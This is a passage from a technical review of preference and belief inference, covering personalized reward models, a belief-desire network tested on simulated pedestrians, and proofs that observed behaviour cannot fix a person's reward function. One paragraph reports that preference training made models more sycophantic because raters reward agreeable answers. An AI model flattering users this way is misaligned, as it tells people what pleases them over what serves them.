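A network learns the base rewards, φ, from many people's choices. For a new person, the system estimates only the weights, λ, using ordinary logistic regression. It chooses each question to reduce its uncertainty about the weights, and needs 10 to 20 answers. In a test, real users preferred the personalized answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time. This is close to FSPO's result, but the baselines differ, so the two figures do not show which method is better. The explicit version has the advantage of producing a range of plausible weights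 as well as a best estimate, though the formula for the range is only an approximation.

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses a weighted sum, but learns starting weights that a few gradient steps can fit to a new person, as MandRIL does for navigation tasks. Its training emphasizes users whose preferences are hard to learn, so unusual users make up a larger share of the effective population than of the actual one.

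Yang, Yuan and Yang (2026), in *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency*, object to synthetic users because such users may lack real people's subtle preferences about style, tone and context. Their system instead groups users with compatible preferences, learns a shared starting point for each group, and adapts it to each user with 20 examples.

Inferring preferences from choices alone remains difficult with all of these methods, and Sun and colleagues proved that a simple network can fail to do it for unfamiliar people. General-purpose models also have trouble. The best frontier model scored below 76% in every domain of *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether a reward model can identify the answer a particular user would prefer.

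### What a win rate measures

FSPO's human study measured a win rate, which is how often people prefer one answer to another, for answers the model generated in the ordinary way. It did not test answers found by searching for the highest implicit reward. A common search method is best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With a large N, that score may be too high by mistake. The implicit reward is especially doubtful for answers to which both π and π_ref assign very low probability, because it depends on the ratio of two tiny probabilities that training did little to make accurate.

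The implicit reward also barely reflects the strength of a preference. For a single pair of answers, if a user chooses one with probability p, the IPO loss is lowest when the reward gap is p − ½. Someone who always picks apples over pears gets a gap of ½, whether they value pears at 8 or at 0. Under the Boltzmann rule, random mistakes would reveal the difference, but the researchers removed most of the inconsistency from their synthetic choices. The resulting reward may still rank answers well, but it would be a poor guide to whether a better holiday is worth an extra thousand dollars.

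A quick choice may also differ from what someone would want after reflection or experience. FSPO's participants read travel tips and recommendations but did not have to follow them. In PRISM-X, preference training made models more sycophantic by half a point on a 10-point scale. Each point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100, even after the researchers accounted for length. Training on such ratings rewards sycophancy, even though participants who enjoy an agreeable answer may later wish the model had disagreed.

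## A network with separate beliefs and desires

FSPO and the other few-shot reward models infer what people prefer from what they choose, but a choice also depends on what the person believes. Someone who never visits a nearby café may dislike it, or may think it has closed. Mentioning the opening hours would help only in the second case. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have thought it was open, or he may have been almost sure it was closed but needed a book badly enough to try anyway. Many combinations of beliefs and desires could explain his walk.

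Inverse planning can infer an agent's beliefs and desires together. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes a scene shown to 16 people. A student walks past a Korean food truck, looks behind a building, sees a Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. The participants judged that the student most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although it wasn't on campus that day. The paper's Bayesian model produced the same inferences, but it needed a hand-written account of how the student sees, updates beliefs and plans.

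In 2021, Oguntola and colleagues used separate modules for beliefs and desires, with hand-written rules for beliefs. Structured Machine Theory of Mind, which Doering and colleagues published in November 2026, also keeps the two separate, but a neural network learns to infer both.

### Pedestrians with false beliefs

The experiments use simulated pedestrians on a map with 24 destinations. There are four destinations in each of six categories: classes, food, study, socializing, exercise and home. Every place is open, but a pedestrian may wrongly believe that some are closed. Each walk has four steps:

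1. The pedestrian picks a category, d, according to its own fixed preferences.
2. It rules out the places in that category that it believes are closed. If none are left, it picks another category.
3. It picks a destination, g, from the remaining places.
4. It takes a path to g that is usually close to the shortest.

If b is 1 for a place the pedestrian believes is open and 0 for one it believes is closed, the probability of each destination in step 3 is

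P(g | d, b) = b_g P(g | d) / Σⱼ bⱼ P(j | d)

where the sum covers the four places in the category. Suppose a pedestrian looking for food normally divides its visits among four cafés in the proportions 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. If it comes to believe that its favorite is closed, the proportions for the other three become 60%, 30% and 10%. An observer that doesn't know about the false belief could conclude that the pedestrian's tastes have changed.

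The training labels include all 24 of the pedestrian's beliefs and its preference, π, for each place, which is the probability of choosing the place's category times the probability of choosing the place within that category. The simulator uses these same beliefs and preferences to choose the destination. This makes them better labels than those for the ToMnet's belief head, which came from reports that did not cause the agents' actions.

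### Three encoders and a bottleneck

The network, BDIBottleneck, is named after the belief-desire-intention model of action, in which beliefs and desires together lead to a plan. It has three transformer encoders. One summarizes ten of the pedestrian's walks as a vector, z_d, another summarizes five recent walks as z_r, and the third summarizes the current walk so far as z_τ. Three output heads then compute

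π̂ = softmax(W_d z_d + c_d)

b̂ = σ(W_b [z_d, z_r] + c_b)

P(g) = softmax(MLP([π̂, b̂, z_τ]))

Here π̂ and b̂ are the inferred desires and beliefs, W and c are learned weights, and the MLP is a small neural network. The belief head compares a pedestrian's usual habits with its recent ones, because a pedestrian that has stopped visiting a place may think the place is closed. The current walk does not affect the inferred beliefs, even though a detour around a favorite café could be evidence about them.

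The goal head gets all its information about earlier walks from the 48 numbers in π̂ and b̂, which form the bottleneck, and never receives z_d or z_r. Researchers can change any of the 48 numbers and rerun the goal head to see how the prediction changes.

Doering and colleagues trained the network on 2,040 walks by 15 pedestrians. The walks covered eight patterns of belief, in which pedestrians believed that between zero and five places were closed. The training loss adds up the errors in the goal, the desires and the beliefs. Belief errors count five times as much as the others, and errors on places believed closed count five times as much again because such places are rare. The network receives mental-state labels only during training.

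### Predicting the destination

The table shows how often each observer's top prediction was correct, as a percentage of 480 test walks by the same 15 pedestrians. Guessing would score 4%.

| Observer | Half the path | Whole path |
|---|---|---|
| Current path only | 28.0 | 44.4 |
| Current path and earlier walks, no mental-state labels | 31.5 | 45.8 |
| Same inputs and labels as BDIBottleneck, no bottleneck | 31.5 | 47.9 |
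| BDIBottleneck | 36.3 | 55.6 |
| Informed Bayesian planner | 34.8 | 93.1 |

BDIBottleneck did equally well with new pedestrians, at 36.1% and 56.9%. The new pedestrians had different preferences from the training pedestrians, but the simulator and the patterns of false belief were the same.

The Bayesian planner starts with how often the pedestrian has visited each place. It assumes that each step goes to a neighboring point, v, with a probability proportional to exp(−β × distance from v to the goal), which closely matches how the simulator generates paths. Halfway through a walk, several destinations usually fit the path, so the estimate of the pedestrian's habits matters a lot. The network estimates those habits about as well as the planner does. By the end, the path is a near-shortest route to only one place, and the planner can identify it.

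The network has to learn about routes from examples. It also averages over all the steps of a walk, which dilutes the final position, and nothing in its input marks the end of the walk. Its accuracy fell slightly, from 58.5% when it saw 90% of the path to 55.6% when it saw the whole path. The researchers describe the planner as an approximate upper bound, but the planner ignores false beliefs, so a better observer is possible.

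The observer without a bottleneck is the most important control because it has the same encoders and learns from the same labels. BDIBottleneck beat it by about five percentage points at the halfway mark and eight at the end. But the order was reversed in a separate robustness test with five training runs, where the observer without a bottleneck scored 25.3% and BDIBottleneck scored 19.6%. The two were almost equal when the simulator included more false beliefs. These results don't establish that the bottleneck improves accuracy, and Doering and colleagues present its main benefit as the ability to edit inferred mental states.

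### Editing desires and beliefs

To test this ability, the researchers stopped each walk halfway, changed the inferred desires or beliefs, and reran the goal head with its other inputs unchanged.

For desires, they substituted a set of preferences typical of another category, such as food. The predicted probability of that category rose by about 15 percentage points when they used the network's average inferences from walks to that category, and by 34 points when they divided all the preference equally among the category's four places.

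Editing beliefs had much less effect. For walks to one of the pedestrian's three favorite places, the researchers marked the true destination as closed and the other places in its category as open. The destination's predicted probability fell by 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 points for new ones. In the simulator, a pedestrian never walks to a place it believes is closed, so the correct probability is zero. When the researchers accounted for repeated walks by the same pedestrian, only the drop for new pedestrians was clearly significant. In a separate analysis of all the test walks, the edit did not lower the destination's probability at all.

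Shuffling the inferred beliefs hardly changed the goal head's predictions (a KL divergence of about 0.002), whereas giving the ToMnet another agent's character embedding made its predictions worse than guessing. The goal head may respond weakly to beliefs because it was trained on the network's own inferred beliefs, which were often wrong, so relying on them would have increased its errors.

These edits test how the goal head uses its inputs, not whether a pedestrian would react the same way. For a stricter test, the researchers made the same change to the simulated pedestrian's mental state and had the simulator choose a new destination. After the edit, the network's top prediction matched that destination 6% to 22% of the time, depending on the type of edit and the simulator settings. The destination was among its top five predictions 33% to 47% of the time, which was better than the chance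 level the researchers estimated by shuffling the destinations.

The scores for desires are still low, given that the edit specifies the new category and the simulator then picks one of only four places in it. Guessing among those four would be right 25% of the time, and a top-five list that included all four would always contain the answer. The network probably did worse because its predictions still depended on the first half of a walk toward the old destination. In the main simulator, where false beliefs are rare, the exact match was only 8% to 10% for both types of edit.

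The researchers also changed the pedestrian's mental state, generated a new walk, and showed the network the first half without editing its inferences. The network correctly predicted the new destination 10% to 18% of the time, compared with 36% on ordinary walks. An observer that relies on someone's past habits may therefore be least accurate just after that person has learned something new.

### Accurate predictions with poor belief inference

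Doering and colleagues also trained a version of the network without the belief head and the encoder for recent walks. Its accuracy in predicting destinations was within one percentage point of the full network's. One reason the difference was small is that pedestrians believe an average of only about three of the 24 places are closed, so most walks would have the same destination with or without those beliefs. Removing desires instead caused a substantial drop in accuracy.

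The full network was also poor at detecting false beliefs. Its F1 score for places believed closed was 33% on the validation walks and 39% on the test walks, while labeling every place closed would give 24%. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged places that the pedestrian believes are closed) with recall (the share of places believed closed that the network flags). The network classified 76.1% of all beliefs correctly, but labeling every place open would be correct about 86% of the time.

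Together, the validation figures imply that the network flagged about five places per walk and was right about one or two. If an assistant told pedestrians that each flagged place was open, about three-quarters of its messages would tell them something they already believed.

The network could therefore predict destinations well without inferring beliefs well, and later training seems to have improved its predictions while worsening its inferences about beliefs. The F1 score peaked at 40% early in training, then fell to 33% by the time the network predicted destinations best. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, found a similar gap in a language model, whose predictions of actions resembled people's but were often inconsistent with its own inferences about mental states.

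Some of the errors may be unavoidable because a few walks contain little evidence about beliefs. Suppose a pedestrian normally visits a café on 10% of its walks and has not been there on the last five. This would happen 59% of the time even if it believed the café was open. If 13.5% of places are believed closed, as in the test data, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the pedestrian believes the café is closed to only 21%. If it normally visited on 40% of its walks, the probability would rise to 67%. The researchers did not calculate exact posteriors for beliefs, so it is unclear how much better another observer could do.

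They attribute the low F1 score mainly to the rarity of false beliefs, since the score rose to 52% in a version of the simulator where about 30% of places were believed closed. However, F1 tends to rise when the thing being detected is more common. Calling every place closed would score 46% in that version, so the network's lead over this trivial strategy shrank from 15 points to 6.

Another possible explanation for the belief head's small contribution is that the desires BDIBottleneck infers contain traces of false beliefs, since the network infers desires and beliefs partly from the same walks. Similar leakage can occur in concept bottleneck models, which make predictions from named concepts that people can inspect. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes how an expert can correct a mistaken concept, which should usually improve the final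 prediction. But a concept's numerical value can also carry unrelated information. According to *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), predictions then don't rely on the concepts as intended and can respond erratically to edits.

### Limits of the simulation

The network learned from only 15 pedestrians and eight patterns of belief. The false beliefs were all of one kind and stayed the same throughout a walk. The list of 24 places is built into the output heads, so the network cannot represent a desire for anywhere else. The inferred desires are only probabilities of choosing each place. These pedestrians ignore distance when they choose a destination, so their walks don't show how far they would go for a favorite café.

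The experiments used no human data, and the method needs a label for every mental state, which recordings of people don't provide. Doering and colleagues suggest looking for indirect evidence in events with known timing. For example, if travelers change their routes only after an operator announces that a station has closed, the change indicates when they learned about the closure. Such evidence would be unreliable for one person but might be useful across many.

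### Inferring beliefs without labels

In February 2026, an overlapping team had tried to do without these labels in *HiVAE* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026). They trained a network with three layers of latent variables, named after beliefs, desires and intentions. Each layer receives the output of the layers before it. The network learned to reconstruct its inputs and predict destinations, using data from 100 simulated pedestrians on a campus map with 3,185 points.

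Using all three layers improved prediction, but the researchers acknowledge that the latent variables are not grounded in actual mental states. As with the ToMnet's modules, the layers are named for what the designers hoped they would represent. BDIBottleneck's labels define what its outputs mean, but those outputs can still be wrong.

HiVAE's results are also puzzling. Its Brier score, a measure of error that is 0 for perfect predictions, was 0.104 with a quarter of the path and 0.102 with 95% of it. A ToMnet's score fell from 0.858 to 0.718. Seeing more of the path should normally help an observer a good deal, especially one that, like HiVAE, treats all pedestrians identically. The researchers credit its use of past preferences, but this doesn't explain how it was so accurate so early without any representation of the individual pedestrian.

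*Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (Chen, Cova and colleagues, 2026) infers beliefs without labels, using records of real people deciding whether to evacuate from wildfires. Its model estimates six beliefs, such as "my home is in danger", from the information each person had, and predicts actions from those beliefs. Without labels, the model could swap the meanings of "yes" and "no" for a belief and predict actions equally well. To prevent this, the method uses a language model's representation of each statement to fix which meaning is which.

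The researchers then compared the inferred beliefs with people's answers to surveys taken after the fires. For most of the six beliefs, the correlation was substantially higher than for the other methods tested. Editing the inferred beliefs also changed the predicted actions systematically. This effect is more likely here than in BDIBottleneck because the action predictor receives only beliefs, with no separate desires or path to rely on. The surveys provide a check that the pedestrian simulations lack, but people answered them after they knew how the fire had turned out, and may not have remembered exactly what they believed at the time.

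## Why accurate prediction does not settle the reward

More data or better training might improve BDIBottleneck's inferences about beliefs. But some uncertainty about what a person wants would remain even if an observer predicted every action correctly. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Different combinations of a reward function and a way of making decisions can produce the same behavior.
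2. Training a network only to predict behavior does not favor one of these combinations over another.
3. Training a network on reward labels from a simulator favors the combinations that are more common in the simulator.
4. Therefore, if the simulator's proportions are wrong, more observations of the same kind cannot correct them.

### A person who walks into a donut shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, studied people choosing where to eat. In a simplified version of their example, a person walks down a street with a donut shop three minutes away and a café one minute farther on, and goes into the donut shop. The person may want donuts, or they may prefer the café, set out for it, and give in to temptation on the way.

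In hyperbolic discounting, a model from psychology that explains temptation, a reward of v after a delay of d is worth v/(1 + d) now. Suppose the tempted person values the café at 4 and donuts at 3. At the start, the café is worth 0.80 (4/5) and the donuts 0.75 (3/4), so the person sets out for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donuts are worth 3 and the café only 2 (4/2), so the person goes in. Someone who values donuts at 4 and the café at 3 takes the same walk into the shop. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), people in experiments reverse their preferences in ways that fit this model.

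If an assistant chooses a route that avoids the shop and leads to the café, the tempted person gains 1 point and the donut lover loses 1 point.

In one of Evans and colleagues' experiments, 50 people saw an agent choose donuts on two trips and the café on one. The trips followed different routes, so temptation could explain the donut choices. 54% of the people thought the agent preferred the café, which is too close to an even split to show which view is more common. A Bayesian model that allowed for temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. This probability depended on the model's prior and rose when the researchers changed the prior to make very noisy agents less likely.

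### Every reward function fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the most general support for the first premise. They define a planner, p, as anything that turns a reward function, R, into a policy, π:

p(R) = π

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" considers an observer who already knows a person's whole policy and so predicts every action perfectly. The paper proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed policy.

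The theorem allows absurd planners, so on its own it is a weak reason to worry about inferring what people want. The donut example is more troubling because it needs only two planners, and both are plausible descriptions of people.

Some ambiguity about the reward remains even when the observer knows the planner and has unlimited data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed that the behavior of a Boltzmann planner determines the reward function except for two kinds of change. One adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, for any function Φ, much like the h terms in PEMIRL's formula. The other shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. For example, suppose someone's only source of fruit is a machine that gives out an apple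 or a pear with equal probability. A person who values apples at 10 and pears at 0 will use it as often as one who values both at 5.

Neither change alters which policy is best in the same environment, so an assistant that acts only there can ignore them. But if the machine starts giving out only pears, the first person should stop using it and the second should keep using it. Skalse and colleagues proved that when the effects of some actions change, a reward function that fits the old behavior perfectly can give those actions any values. The result assumes that rewards can depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself.

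### Why simplicity does not help

The second premise holds because explanations that predict the same actions have the same training loss. A network might still favor the simpler explanation, which is a good rule in much of science.

Armstrong and Mindermann examined this possibility using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. They showed that three useless explanations are among the simplest that fit any policy:

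- The person ignores rewards, and every reward is zero.
- The person always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and whatever they do earns 1 point.
- The person always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and whatever they do earns −1.

Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also adds almost nothing to the program's length. So the explanation that a person likes donuts and seeks what they like is about as simple as the explanation that they hate donuts and seek what they hate.

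These results hold for programming languages that can briefly express the conversions between explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the explanations people find sensible are more complex than the useless ones. Neural networks do not minimize program length, so some other bias might lead a real network to avoid the useless explanations, but low prediction error would not show that this bias was correct.

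Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions", which observation alone cannot supply. One such assumption in the donut example is that the person's preference at the start of the walk is the real one and the change of mind at the door is a lapse.

### How the simulator's proportions decide the answer

Designers can supply such assumptions through reward labels. As Schwarzer and colleagues proved, a network trained on labels approaches the average reward under the posterior for its training distribution. In the donut example, both kinds of person always enter the shop, so each visit has a probability of 1 under either explanation. If t is the share of simulated people who are tempted, then after n visits

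P(tempted | n visits) = t × 1ⁿ / (t × 1ⁿ + (1 − t) × 1ⁿ) = t

The average value of avoiding the shop is t − (1 − t), or 2t − 1. The table shows the results for two simulators.

| Want donuts : tempted | Estimated value of donuts | Estimated value of café | Value of avoiding the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 : 1 | 3.9 | 3.1 | −0.8 |
| 3 : 7 | 3.3 | 3.7 | +0.4 |

An assistant trained on the first simulator leaves the route alone, and one trained on the second avoids the shop. Watching the same walk for a year would not change either decision. If nine in ten real users want donuts, the second assistant loses them an average of 0.8 points per trip, though it estimates a gain of 0.4. The share of agents with a high penalty for moving had the same effect on inferences about favorite objects.

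A small difference in behavior would let the evidence build up. Suppose tempted people in the second simulator resist one time in ten. After 20 visits in a row, the probability that the person is tempted falls from 0.70 to 0.22, and the assistant stops avoiding the shop. But if real tempted people almost never resist, these visits are weak evidence, and the assistant has become more confident in the wrong answer. More data helps only if the simulator accurately represents how the two kinds of people differ.

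### Observing people in other environments

One reply is to watch the person somewhere else. If the shop and the café are equally far away in opposite directions, the tempted person goes to the café and the donut lover goes to the shop. One trip then shows which type the person is, whatever the proportions of the two types in the simulator. This weakens the first premise, because explanations that predict the same behavior on one street may predict different behavior on another.

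Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer choose the environments. Their method estimates which environment would reveal most about the uncertain parts of the reward function, then requests a demonstration there. In a test with 100 random mazes, one version did as well with 20 demonstrations as a method that cycled through the mazes did with 100. That version often chose mazes with unreachable goals. The simulated expert wandered at random in them, which showed that it valued all the reachable squares equally.

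Villin and colleagues also proved that, after an initial period, the error across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. In a new environment, a further error can remain because of aspects of the reward function that none of the available environments reveal. More demonstrations in those environments cannot reduce this error. However, the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that sufficiently different environments can guarantee transfer even when the reward function is not fully identified.

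The main guarantees assume that the expert is optimal apart from a known amount of randomness. For other experts, Villin and colleagues add an error proportional to how far the expert falls short. A tempted person falls short systematically, so an observer that allows only for random mistakes would see the person choose donuts on one street and the café on another, and conclude that the person is noisy or nearly indifferent. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that more environments may not resolve the ambiguity when the planner is unknown.

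### When the model of human behavior is wrong

Most methods for inferring rewards return an answer even if their model of the person is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that the inferred reward function is still well defined in this case, but may not be the person's own.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the standard models of behavior tolerate some mistakes but are highly sensitive to others. Even a slight error in the discount factor, or in the account of what actions do, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. They also cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong models of behavior caused large errors that shrank as the models improved. Better psychology should therefore help, but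 even a nearly correct model may not recover the reward function accurately.

Another common assumption is that the person already knows what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still finding out. It first assumes only that the person's average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks to zero. An observer can then do almost as well as the person by copying their latest choice. But for any method of estimating the full reward function, there is some learner for whom the estimate never becomes accurate.

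For example, someone might try several places for lunch and settle on the café. The observer can learn to recommend the café without learning whether donuts are a close second, which would matter if the café closed. The observer can learn more if it may assume that the person instead settles into Boltzmann behavior, in which they keep making occasional mistakes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the observer can then recover the person's values from how often they choose each option, provided that β is known and the values have a fixed total.

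### Asking people and using other signals

Asking people what they want also weakens the first premise, since two people who take the same path may answer differently. The conclusion applies only to more observations of the same kind, and answers are a different kind.

Skalse and colleagues calculated how much comparisons can reveal in principle. If people compare short stretches of behavior, make mistakes according to the Boltzmann rule, and answer each question many times, their answers determine the reward for everything that can happen in the environment. If they make no mistakes, their answers show only which option is better, not by how much. The first result depends on unlimited data and on the exact pattern of mistakes, so it is an upper limit on what real questionnaires could reveal.

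Answers are also behavior, and interpreting them requires a model of how people answer. The tempted person might say "café" at breakfast and "donuts" at the door. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which question order changed what people said about their values, and in which some participants changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument.

Wrong proportions can also stop an assistant from asking. With the 9-to-1 simulator, an honest answer appears to be worth 0.1 points, because the assistant would change its route for one person in ten. If the annoyance of being asked subtracts 0.2 points, the assistant doesn't ask. But if seven in ten real users are tempted, the answer would have been worth 0.7 points.

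Sun and colleagues found that response times can distinguish people with strong preferences from people with weak ones, even when their choices look alike. But a long pause at the shop door could mean that the person is nearly indifferent or is resisting temptation. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two data sources reduces ambiguity about the reward when each resolves something the other leaves open. However, most of the sources they studied have similar ambiguities within a single environment.

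Researchers can also observe people in tasks where the reward is known and see what kinds of mistakes they make. This weakens the third premise by replacing guessed proportions with measured ones. Schwarzer and colleagues tested their supervised method on an existing gridworld benchmark with several types of faulty planner. Plans based on the rewards it inferred earned nearly as much reward as plans based on the true rewards for every type. However, the demonstrators were simulated, and real people may not make the same mistakes in these tasks as they do in ordinary life. Someone paid to reach a café may find it easier to walk past the donuts than they would on an ordinary day.

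### Keeping several reward functions

An observer can report a probability for each reward function instead of choosing one. This shows the assistant that it may be wrong, but the probabilities come from the simulator's proportions, so all three premises still hold.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, avoid these proportions. They keep the set F of all reward functions that fit the evidence, without weighting them, and choose the option x with the smallest worst-case loss:

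min over x of max over r in F of L(r, x)

L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward function. Lazzati and Metelli's method avoids the third premise, but it does not always produce a useful decision. In the donut example, either route loses 1 point if the assistant has misjudged the person. Tossing a coin to choose the route reduces the worst expected loss to 0.5, and no other rule does better. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that some problems have no safe solution without more feedback, but their method can identify these cases because it calculates the worst-case loss before the assistant acts.

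The set also depends on a model of behavior. If the designers assume that people always go where they most want to go, the set will not include the tempted person's preference for the café. The assistant could then calculate a worst-case loss of zero for leaving the route alone and still be wrong.

### Uses that need only a forecast

Some purposes don't require knowing which reward explains a person's behavior. A delivery robot on the same pavement has to know that the person is about to turn into the donut shop so that it can keep out of the way. Both explanations predict the turn, so the robot doesn't need to choose between them. It needs only what Ho and Griffiths call a forward model. Skalse and Abate make a related point about imitation, where an inferred reward function only has to help reproduce the behavior.

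In Villin and colleagues' experiments, methods that copied the expert did about as well as methods that inferred a reward when all the environments revealed the same information about the reward function. But when the environments differed in irregular ways, the best copying method had a worst-case loss of 0.20 in new environments, compared with 0.13 for the best reward-learning method.

A forecast may also fail because of what the machine does. Ho and Griffiths note that people change their behavior in response to the systems around them, so a robot that moves toward the doorway may make the person stop or walk around it. The robot can account for this by including its own movements in the forecast. A navigation app that decides whether to send the person past the shop needs more than a forecast, because even a perfect prediction of what the person would do on each route doesn't show which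 outcome they would prefer.
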